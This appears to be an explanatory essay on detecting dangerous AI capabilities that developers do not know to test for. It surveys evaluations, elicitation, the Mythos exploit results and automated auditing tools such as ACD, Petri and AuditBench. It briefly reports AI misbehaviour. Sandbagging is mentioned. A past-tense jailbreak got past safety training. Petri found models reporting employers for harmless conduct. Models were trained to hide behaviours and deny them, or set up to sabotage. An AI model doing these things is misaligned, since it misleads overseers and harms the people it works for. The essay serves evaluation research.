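# Detecting Dangerous Capabilities That a Model's Developers Do Not Know to Test For

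## What it means for a capability to be unknown

An unknown capability is something an AI model can do that its developers have not recognised. Many unknown capabilities are harmless, but they matter when they could help someone cause serious damage. Companies that build large models test them before release for a list of hazards, including help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. A model can pass every test and still have a dangerous capability that nobody thought to put on the list.

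A capability here is anything a model can do under some way of using it, whether or not it does so by default. For example, a chatbot that answers a chemistry question badly on its own but well when it can search a database has the capability to answer it well.

Suppose a company trains a model on ordinary chemistry textbooks, journal articles and patents. None of them contains a complete route for making a certain hazardous substance, but the pieces of one are spread across several texts. The model might be able to assemble the route, though nobody at the company intended this and perhaps nobody has asked whether it can. The capability would be difficult to discover from the training data, since no search through the texts would find a dangerous document.

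Two other problems are easy to confuse with unknown capabilities. A model may deliberately hide an ability that its developers already know about, which is one form of sandbagging. A model may also be inclined to do harm, which is a tendency rather than a capability.

### How a model comes to have abilities nobody listed

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple arithmetic units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number on. The numbers the network computes this way are its activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input. Some methods of looking for hidden abilities work by reading or changing the activations.

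Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model itself with a single function, p_θ, where θ stands for the weights. The function takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a vector z with one score for each token in the vocabulary. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities, typically by giving token i the probability exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. The procedure then picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the instructions in the prompt, the tools, the filters and the way of picking tokens. The same p_θ can do well under some conditions and badly under others.

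Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the process roughly as follows. During pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce each mistake the network makes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, to improve it in one domain or change its manner. Reinforcement learning, another late stage, rewards some outputs and penalises others. Anyone with sufficient access can also fine-tune a finished model, so evaluators use fine-tuning for testing as well.

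Nobody ever writes down what a model should know. The basic objective in pre-training is to predict the next word, and the algorithm keeps whatever reduces the error. Knowing some chemistry helps to predict the next word of a chemistry paper, so the model can pick up chemistry this way. Nobody can simply read off what it has learned afterwards, because the network stores that knowledge across many neurons at once. According to the survey, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge from a training run. A developer may therefore know the data and the training method in great detail and still have to test the model to find out what it can do.

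### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

Developers usually look for dangerous capabilities with dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified hazardous thing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, gave an early general description of the approach. It distinguishes these tests from "alignment evaluations", which assess whether a model is disposed to use its abilities for harm. It lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation. The paper describes this list as non-exhaustive.

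Testing for a dangerous capability starts with a specific threat. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants evaluators to state the harmful outcome, the actor, the resources the actor already has, and the bottleneck the model would remove. In the chemistry case, the actor might be a trained chemist who has a laboratory but no route, and the bottleneck might be the rare skill of planning one. These details matter because the same model can be nearly useless to one person and decisive for another. Musheno points out that a model can explain uranium enrichment without supplying the centrifuges.

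Evaluators then turn the threat into tasks. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at that task. A grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. It may be code that compares the answer with a stored one, a second model that follows a written rubric, or a human expert. Code is cheap and fast, but it tends to reject valid answers in a form its author did not expect. Human experts are the most trustworthy graders but also the slowest.

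Next, the evaluators run the model, usually several times per task because its answers vary. If it succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a model that gets a route right once in a hundred attempts on average, the chance of seeing a success is about 63% in a hundred attempts and about 10% in ten. A 1% success rate would be a failure in a customer-service product, but it may be enough to make a model dangerous when the route is hazardous, because a chemist who can recognise a correct answer needs only one.

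The score also depends on elicitation, in which evaluators try to get the best performance the model is capable of by rewording prompts, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that a good set of evaluations should use such methods to surface latent capabilities. Without elicitation, a low score may reflect the test rather than the model's ability. Anthropic's engineers, writing about ordinary product testing, advise that when a leading model fails every one of many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task, not an incapable model. I expect this advice to be harder to follow when testing for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators welcome a score of zero and are less inclined to look for faults in it.

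### Why the design reaches only what someone described

Harding and Sharadin explain why every test is a test for something in particular. On their analysis, a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". To test for one, an evaluator must first choose a set of queries and a success condition for each. Their example is testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The evaluator collects vases already known to be real or forged, asks Kevin about each, and checks his answers. If the vases come from another dynasty, the results are evidence about his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. However many vases the evaluator used, the test would not reveal that Kevin can also pick locks.

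Evaluation software has the same limit. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for running dangerous capability evaluations, can host tests in any domain, but its "domain coverage depends entirely on the modules supplied", which somebody has to write.

A test can have a good query and still have a faulty success condition. Anthropic's engineers describe a test in which their model Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designer had foreseen, so it "failed" the test as written. A chemistry grader given only the published route to a substance could similarly mark down an unpublished route that works.

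Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged much of this in 2023. The limitations they named included unknown threat models and "capability overhang", meaning abilities that a model has but the research community has not noticed. Their example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when prompted to write out its intermediate steps, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting.

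Evaluation has since become routine, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment, and that research into suitable measures is immature and fragmented. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, even after testing, that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Those hazards had been on the lists for years.

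### Three forms of ignorance

Developers can fail to know about a capability in three ways, and the remedies differ.

A capability has an *unknown level* when developers test for that kind of ability but do not know how strong it is. In the chemistry case, they have written tasks that test whether a model can assemble routes from scattered texts. But the tasks may be so easy that the model solves them all, which leaves its limit unknown, or there may be too few trials to catch a rare success. Harder tasks and more trials would help.

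An *unknown method* means that the developers have thought of the ability but not of the prompt, tool or training that brings it out. For example, they might ask a model for a complete chemical synthesis route, get an incoherent answer, and conclude that it cannot plan one. The model might succeed if they split the request into smaller questions, gave it access to a reaction database, or fine-tuned it on planning routes for harmless compounds. Repeating the same prompt would not reveal this. The change that works can also be unexpected, as when researchers got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

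An *unknown kind* is an ability that nobody has described, so no test for it exists. For example, developers might test whether a model can recite hazardous synthesis routes from the literature, never considering that it might devise a new one. They would then have no task, success condition or grader for that ability. If the model produced such a route in answer to an innocent question, the person reading it might mistake it for ordinary chemistry.

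The boundary between an unknown level and an unknown method is not sharp, since a poor method produces a low score, which looks like a low level. The two problems need different fixes. When the kind of capability is unknown, there is no score at all. A detection method is best judged by which of these forms of ignorance it reduces. One that makes an existing chemistry test far more accurate improves knowledge of the level but may not help find unknown kinds of capability.

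### Whether models combine what no single text contains

The chemistry example assumes that a model can combine facts from separate documents. *Connecting the Dots*, a 2024 study, tested a simple version of this ability.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) addresses the worry that a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data may leave hints from which a model can infer it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that gave only distances and directions between known cities and five cities with invented names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, with 5,045 examples for each. They added noise to the distances and left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres of each hidden city. No document identified City 50337 as Paris, but the model correctly answered which country it was in and what people ate there more often than their baseline would predict, without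 writing out any reasoning.

The models seem to have connected the information during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the same documents into the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities. The effect was unreliable, particularly when smaller models faced complicated structures. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also reports mixed results. GPT-4o could use facts it had learned earlier about invented chatbots to work out which one had produced certain example replies, though not for every behaviour, and the smaller GPT-4o mini could not do it at all.

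A synthesis route is harder to piece together from training texts than the identity of a city. Thousands of distances all indicate Paris, while each step of a route might appear only once or twice, and the steps have to follow one another. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that models can link facts in this way. In one test, the prompt held three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required linking two of these facts. The model had to give the year without writing out its reasoning. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Among models of up to eight billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens, only the largest Transformer reached about 50%, and it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the prompt also held 500 tokens of background text. Without that text, every model scored at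 least 99.1% on a version that required only one fact.

Those models are small compared with the leading ones of late 2026, and the ban on written reasoning is a severe handicap. Leading models now write out long chains of intermediate steps, and a model that cannot link two facts silently may be able to link many in writing. The hazardous route is therefore more plausible for a model that can reason at length and check its work with tools than for one that must answer at once. If that is right, short direct questions, the easiest tasks to write and grade, are also the least likely to reveal the route.

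## How unexpected capabilities have come to light

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in July 2020, with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as the company's previous model. Lynch (2021) wrote in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* that the model's developers and early users showed it generating computer code and making websites from descriptions in plain English. According to Digital Trends, developers began posting such demonstrations on Twitter shortly after OpenAI announced a way for outside programs to use the model, and one engineer set up a website to collect the best ones.

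At a conference in 2023, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, described how the company discovered some of GPT-3's abilities. The Washington Post reported his remarks in a story that The Day reprinted as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. During training, he said, the company noticed abilities it had not anticipated, such as speaking Italian and writing code in Python. It did not learn that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript until after release, when a user tweeted about it. "You have to deploy it to a million people", he said, before you discover some of what it can do.

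It is not certain who first saw GPT-3 make a website, because Amodei was speaking nearly three years after the event and Lynch credits developers as well as users, but the delay was short either way. OpenAI already knew that the model could write some code, so this was a new use of a known ability. It had learned of the coding ability itself only when someone at the company saw the model write code. Users were well placed to find more because there were many of them, with different jobs, and anyone can see whether a web page works.

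### A better prompt for arithmetic

Chain-of-thought prompting was not discovered until several months after GPT-3's broad release, according to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023).

In May 2022, about two years after GPT-3's release, Kojima, Gu and colleagues published *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They gave a model a question and started its answer with "Let's think step by step." The model continued with a chain of reasoning. They then gave the question and the reasoning back to the model, with a phrase asking for the final answer, and took the first number it produced. They used the same opening sentence for every kind of problem.

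The table gives their results on two sets of arithmetic word problems. MultiArith and GSM8K both require several steps of calculation.

| What the prompt contained | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| The question and two examples with answers | 33.7% | 15.6% |
| The question and eight examples with answers | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
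| The question and eight examples with written reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

At the time, the usual way to get more out of a model was to show it examples. The model could solve more than twice as many of the problems with a method that was not yet known, but an evaluator who went from two examples to eight would have seen almost no change and could reasonably have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

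The same sentence raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith, so the effect was not limited to OpenAI's models. But it lowered the OpenAI model's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%, and a researcher who had tried it there first might have dropped the idea. The OpenAI figures are for text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that the company had trained further to follow instructions, so they do not show how much arithmetic the 2020 model could have done.

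Even researchers who were studying written reasoning overlooked its simplest version, in which the model is given no worked examples. According to Kojima and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the technique in an earlier paper took such examples so much for granted that they did not report scores without them.

OpenAI could not have calculated any of this from the training run. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that as such models grow, their average error in predicting text falls predictably, but their specific abilities are unpredictable. Bowman notes that OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's average error from small models that together used about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 did. But he also describes a collection of 202 tasks on which larger models improved gradually on some, improved abruptly on others, and got worse on still others. Bowman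 concluded that no known evaluation or analysis could rule out another surprise like step-by-step reasoning.

### Questions that nobody had asked

Radiologists widely believed that a patient's race was almost impossible to tell from a medical image. Few researchers had checked whether software could do it, although American regulators were already clearing AI systems that read such images. Researchers then found that software for diagnosing chest X-rays wrongly classified some groups of patients, including Black patients, as healthy more often than others, even when it was given only the image. One possible explanation was that the software could recognise race.

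In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks on X-rays labelled with each patient's self-reported race, then tested them on new patients, including some from other collections of images. They measured performance by AUC, which for Black patients, for example, is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, and 0.81 on mammograms.

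The researchers then tried to find out what information the networks were using, but they never identified it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. A network given any one ninth of the X-ray usually scored almost as well as one given the whole image. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, the radiologists among them could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray, but networks trained on such images still performed well.

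These networks were trained with race labels, so the experiment shows that the images contain information about race and that ordinary networks can extract it. It does not show whether a network trained only to diagnose disease also learns to recognize race. One of the study's authors wrote in a blog post, quoted in *ai has the worst superpower medical racism*, that such networks do.

Other kinds of medical data give mixed results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but were less accurate for race and generalized poorly to other hospitals. The researchers think those networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between groups. But Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from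 vital signs alone. Indirect inference would still matter to patients, because a network could still treat them differently by race.

The people who built and used diagnostic software did not know that neural networks could identify a patient's race from medical images. Researchers had shown in 2018 that networks could tell a person's sex and age from a photograph of the retina, which made race a natural next thing to test. But the first thorough study of race came three or four years later, prompted by a pattern of errors in the software's ordinary use.

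*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how a drug-discovery company found a dangerous capability in its own software. The company's model proposed new molecules, and a scoring rule steered it away from those likely to be toxic. After a conference on the misuse of science invited them to speak, the researchers tried rewarding toxicity instead. Within hours, the model had proposed thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons agents. The researchers made none of these substances, so the toxicity of the new molecules is only predicted. The model had had this capability for as long as the company had been using it, but its designers had not thought of it as a weapons risk, even though they worked with toxicity every day.

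Language models sometimes work out who wrote a text. The best-known examples involve GPT-4 before OpenAI turned it into a chatbot. That version continues whatever text a user supplies. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, tried it as a writing assistant and set up an imaginary conversation about his draft. The character it was playing repeatedly insisted that the text was by Drexler. In another case, a programmer gave the model two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post. After about two rounds, it produced a link to her drafts that contained her name.

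These stories are second-hand, and they leave out how often the model names the wrong person. A model may also be much more likely to recognise someone who has published a lot than someone who hasn't. If models can identify writers reliably, they could help someone unmask an anonymous writer.

Standard tests were unlikely to find this ability because they usually give a chatbot a specified task, and these guesses appeared when the model was free to continue a text in any way. Companies also train chatbots not to make things up, which discourages bold guesses. Evaluators who had no test for the ability did not know to look for it. Now that people have described it, the remaining difficulty is largely how to test for it, since a chatbot may decline to guess even when it could guess correctly.

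### Surprises in abilities already under test

At the 2023 conference Amodei also worried that a company could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks "and not even know" it. Three years later Anthropic, which he had co-founded, made Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at cyberattacks. The company discovered this before offering the model to the public.

The surprise was mainly how well Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program, called a vulnerability, to make the program do something its owner has not allowed, such as run an attacker's commands. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos with an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, on vulnerabilities that Opus had found in the Firefox web browser. Opus turned them into working exploits only twice in several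 hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181.

A broader test gave similar results. The researchers ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crashes they could cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 at most, and only once, while Mythos reached level 5 on ten programs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

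Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos to have these capabilities. They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities. This is plausible, since repairing a flaw requires understanding how it works.

Hacking was already a well-known kind of ability, however, and the British government's AI Security Institute has tested models for it since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had been measuring exploit-writing too, and only a month earlier had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding vulnerabilities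 than at exploiting them. Anthropic did not know how large the next improvement would be, so Mythos is a case of a known ability at an unknown level.

The public tests of exploit-writing were also too easy to show how good Mythos was when Anthropic announced it, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Two harder tests appeared within weeks. One uses 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos exploited 21 of them to run code of its choice, and no other model did this even once with the same setup. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos was still improving at the largest computing budget it tried, so even the institute's result is a lower bound on the model's ability.

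Outside researchers have asked whether Anthropic exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-writing, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a large jump, but less dramatic than the Firefox figures suggest. One possible reason is that an exploit needs many steps in a row to go right, so a moderate improvement in every step can look like a sudden new ability. If a model gets each of 20 independent steps right 80% of the time, it completes all of them about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes them about 36% of the time.

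Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding vulnerabilities. Companies that used it reported finding far more than before, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them. Mythos found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned.

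The most recent case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

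The companies say that they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release. They were therefore already testing for this kind of ability, but again did not know how strong it was. They have withheld their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long either model had the ability before anyone noticed, or how much the researchers helped. The results seem to have exceeded what the companies had planned for. Both had expected to move their own systems to the newer standards several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

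### How far the known cases can be trusted as a sample

In most of these cases, someone found the capability by trying something new or by testing for a kind of ability already on a list. For example, a user asked for a website, and a drug company reversed a scoring rule. Anthropic and OpenAI found the hacking and cryptographic abilities because they were looking for them. None of these discoveries began with someone noticing an ability while examining a model's internal workings.

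Trying things out and running standard tests are the methods people use most, so the number of discoveries they produce doesn't show that they are the best methods. If nearly all searching takes these forms, nearly all discoveries will come from them, even if some rarely used method would find more for the same effort.

The larger problem is that the list includes only capabilities that someone has found. Suppose a model has 100 unknown capabilities. Fifty of them each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing up in any one use, and the other fifty each have a 1 in 100 million chance. If uses are independent, people will almost certainly have seen all of the first fifty after a million uses. Each of the other fifty will have had only about a 1% chance of being seen, so the expected number found is 0.5. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that unknown capabilities come to light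 quickly, even though about half of the 100 were still hidden.

The recorded delays are misleading for the same reason. Researchers took months to notice step-by-step reasoning and years to ask the question about X-rays, but an ability that takes ten years to find cannot yet appear in the record of any recent model. The average delay among known cases is therefore shorter than the average for all unknown capabilities, by an amount nobody can determine.

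Dangerous capabilities probably go unreported more often than harmless ones. Someone who gets a hazardous synthesis route from a chatbot and wants to use it has good reason to keep quiet, unlike someone who gets a chatbot to build a website. The developer can learn of such a dangerous discovery only by monitoring how people use the model after release. Companies also have reasons to stay quiet, and the joint statement on cryptography shows that they can disclose that a capability exists while leaving out almost all the details. Some dangerous capabilities are also hard to recognise. Mythos's exploits either worked or did not, but a new synthesis route can look like ordinary chemistry.

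The list shows that unknown capabilities have occurred in all three forms and that some went unnoticed despite heavy public use or years of work by specialists. It gives no basis for estimating how many remain undiscovered.

These cases also cannot show whether developers are getting better at anticipating capabilities. The surprises in GPT-3 included a method that nobody had tried, while the two cases from 2026 involved abilities that companies were already testing for. Developers may now have better lists of what to test for. But a company can measure an unexpectedly high score on an existing test within days, whereas an unknown kind of ability stays undiscovered until somebody thinks to look for it. The 2026 models have been in use for less time than GPT-3 had when Kojima and colleagues published their prompt.

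## Using models to invent the tests

Few published safety tests look for new risks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 covered risks that someone had already defined, while only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. Language models can write test questions much faster than people can, so several groups have tried using one model to invent tests for another.

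The broadest attempt is Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), which Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) describe in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. A "scientist" model proposes tasks to test a "subject" model and writes the rules for scoring them. The same model can play both roles.

### How Automated Capability Discovery works

ACD builds an archive of tasks over thousands of rounds, starting with trivial ones such as repeating the words "Hello, world!" In each round, the software gives the scientist one earlier task that the subject solved, along with summaries of some others, and prompts it for an "interestingly new" one. The scientist's standing instructions are to explore different domains and look for tasks that could reveal surprising capabilities or failures, with no mention of danger.

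The scientist writes each proposal as a "task family", which is a short program in three parts. The first part holds the data for two tasks of the same type. The second turns the data into instructions for the subject, and the third scores the subject's answer 1 or 0. If a task has a single right answer, the program can check for it directly. Otherwise, the program passes the answer to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which judges it and returns yes or no. For the chemistry example, the data might be the names of two compounds, the instructions might be to give a route to each, and the scoring rule might list what an acceptable route must contain.

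ACD runs the draft on the subject and shows the scientist the results. The scientist can revise the draft up to five times, to fix errors in the program or to make the tasks harder if the subject solved them easily.

A novelty filter then keeps the archive from filling up with near copies. A separate model turns a summary of the new family into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The summary includes the family's name, the capability it measures, a sample instruction and whether the subject succeeded. The software finds the five archived families with the closest embeddings, so that GPT-4o doesn't have to compare each proposal with more than a thousand others. GPT-4o is shown these five with the new family and makes a subjective judgment about whether the new one is interestingly different.

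The subject model may write out its reasoning before it answers. ACD tests it on each task five times and counts the task as solved if it succeeds at least three times. The archive keeps both the tasks the model solves and those it fails, because a developer may want to know about both.

When the rounds are over, the software clusters the tasks by their embeddings. The scientist picks up to three surprising successes and three surprising failures from each cluster, explains them, and combines its comments into a report on the subject.

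### What it found in GPT-4o

Lu and colleagues ran ACD for 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o in both roles. The filter let through 1,330 task families, which formed 25 clusters on subjects ranging from logic puzzles and debugging to contracts and cooking. The run cost $450, or about 9 cents for each proposal and 34 cents for each one kept. Near the end, about 20% of proposals were still passing the filter, compared with 27% over the whole run, so the search was slowing down but was far from exhausted. (Estimating how much such a search has missed is a separate problem, with its own statistical methods.)

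In one striking failure, GPT-4o had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12. ACD also worked when the scientist model could not have read about the model it was testing. The researchers used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, to examine a version of Meta's small Llama3-8B model released in July 2024. That run produced 1,395 new task families, and Llama3-8B solved only 28% of those in the puzzle cluster.

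To check the results, the researchers paid people with chatbot experience to review the tasks that GPT-4o had generated to test itself, with up to two minutes for each. These reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and their judgments of GPT-4o's answers mostly matched the automatic scores (F1 = 0.86).

F1 combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of answers the automatic scorer passed that people also passed. Recall, R, is the share of answers people passed that the scorer also passed. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so perfect agreement would give 1. A scorer that passed everything would get 0.67 if people had passed half of the answers, and 0.86 if they had passed three quarters. Lu and colleagues describe their F1 figures as class-balanced, so 0.67 is probably the fairer baseline for their score of 0.86. Even against that baseline, the improvement is smaller than a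 score of 0.86 suggests.

The scorer also marked too many wrong answers as correct, particularly on hard tasks. People found many more wrong answers on tasks they rated as harder, but the automatic success rate hardly changed. That rate was about 89% across all 1,330 families, and the table gives it for eight of the clusters.

| Cluster | Task families | Automatic success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal interpretation and contracts | 41 | 100.0% |
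| Dialogue and social situations | 61 | 100.0% |
| Cooking recipes | 32 | 100.0% |
| Scientific hypotheses and experiment design | 69 | 98.6% |
| Data interpretation | 49 | 77.6% |
| Spatial manipulation and navigation | 51 | 74.5% |
| Puzzles | 104 | 70.2% |
| Advanced mathematics | 31 | 54.8% |

GPT-4o scored highest on tasks where a wrong answer is hardest to prove wrong. It may really have been better at drafting contracts than at mathematics, but a judge that gives too much credit for fluent writing would produce the same pattern. I doubt GPT-4o designed sound experiments 98.6% of the time.

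Even a published highlight seems to contain an error of this kind. One task described an object that looked from the side like a rectangle with a triangle on top, and GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid. This is wrong because a pyramid standing on its base looks like a triangle from the side, with no rectangle under it. ACD still passed the answer, and the researchers presented it as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

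The researchers had picked their highlights by hand after two other methods failed. Survey participants marked about 37% of the results as surprising, which was too many to be useful. The researchers also asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but it sometimes flagged trivial successes and missed failures they found remarkable. So ACD can produce a thousand results overnight, but someone still has to read them to find the important ones.

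The successes Lu and colleagues chose include a 3-by-3 magic square, the rules of a card game and a riddle about gravity. Few developers would have been surprised that GPT-4o could do these things. The experiment shows that a model can write a wide range of mostly sensible tests at very low cost, but not that the tests reveal important abilities developers had missed. Lu and colleagues recommend ACD as a supplement to existing safety tests.

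### What other methods need in advance

ACD needs little from people beyond a few trivial starting tasks. Most other methods of generating tests need a description of what to look for, which makes them narrower but often more thorough.

In an early example from 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write large numbers of questions to test for behaviours that the researchers had described. Yu and colleagues count this work as one of their two exceptions because it revealed problems that nobody had predicted, including some that got worse as models grew. The researchers had to name each behaviour, but they did not have to predict how it would change with a model's size, so the tests could still reveal something unexpected.

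*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the process. A researcher describes a behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios that might bring it out, simulates the user and any tools, and scores the resulting conversations. The best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations. Bloom is meant to measure how often a known behaviour occurs.

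Another approach starts with the answer and looks for the question. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train an "investigator" model to find a prompt x that makes a target model produce a given response y. Searching through all possible prompts would be hopeless. Instead, they give the target ordinary prompts, record its responses, and train the investigator on the pairs in reverse, so that it learns to guess the prompt from the response. Further training then maximises

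E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁H(p_θ) − β₂H(p_θ, p_m),

where p_m is the target model and p_θ is the investigator. The first term is high when the prompts make the desired response likely. The second rewards variety in the prompts. The third penalises prompts that the target model itself would find improbable, which keeps them readable.

Without enough pressure for variety, the investigator tended to settle on one trick, telling the target to repeat the desired response. The researchers therefore trained it in several rounds, penalizing prompts that earlier rounds would have produced. The penalty serves much the same purpose as ACD's novelty filter. On a subset of a standard collection of harmful requests, the investigators eventually succeeded on every item against Llama-3.1 8B and on 98% against a larger Llama model.

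Investigators of this kind are well suited to finding an unknown method, but they are less helpful when nobody knows the answer. Searching for a prompt that produces a particular synthesis route would require someone to supply the route, and the investigator might just put it in the prompt. The target would then be copying the route, so its response would not show whether it can plan one. Li and colleagues can also use a written criterion instead of an exact response, but then another model has to recognise a correct route.

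To use Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, a researcher only has to write a "seed instruction" that describes a situation to explore in plain language. An auditor model then holds a long conversation with the target model, inventing tools and their outputs as it goes. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts so that people can read the most worrying ones. In a pilot with 14 models and 111 seed instructions, Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report their simulated employers for wrongdoing, even when the employer was doing something harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

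Petri can therefore find things its users did not expect, but only in situations they chose. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. The non-profit Meridian Labs has since taken over the project, and its *Inspect Petri* documentation lists more than 170 built-in seeds. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri mainly tests for bad tendencies, such as deception, so a model could do well on it and still have a dangerous capability.

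It is hard to know how much such tools miss, because nobody has a full list of what a real model would do. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it. An investigating agent, which did not know what the behaviour was, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs, compared with 30.9% when the agent could also read conversations that Petri had produced from its standard seeds. The researchers attribute Petri's poor result to those seeds, which mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage.

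The best result, 58.0%, came from a tool in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. This supports ACD's premise that variety matters, although the gain largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But the behaviours were fairly easy to describe and the agent knew there was something to find, whereas an evaluator looking for an unknown capability has neither advantage.

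Human readers can catch some of what an automated auditor misses. In another exercise, Anthropic tested its audit on three models set up to sabotage its work. The automated auditor found only one, and a person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts.

Two later projects adapted ACD's methods. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) started by choosing a domain, mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini divided it into 10 areas and 78 capabilities and wrote 8,529 tasks.

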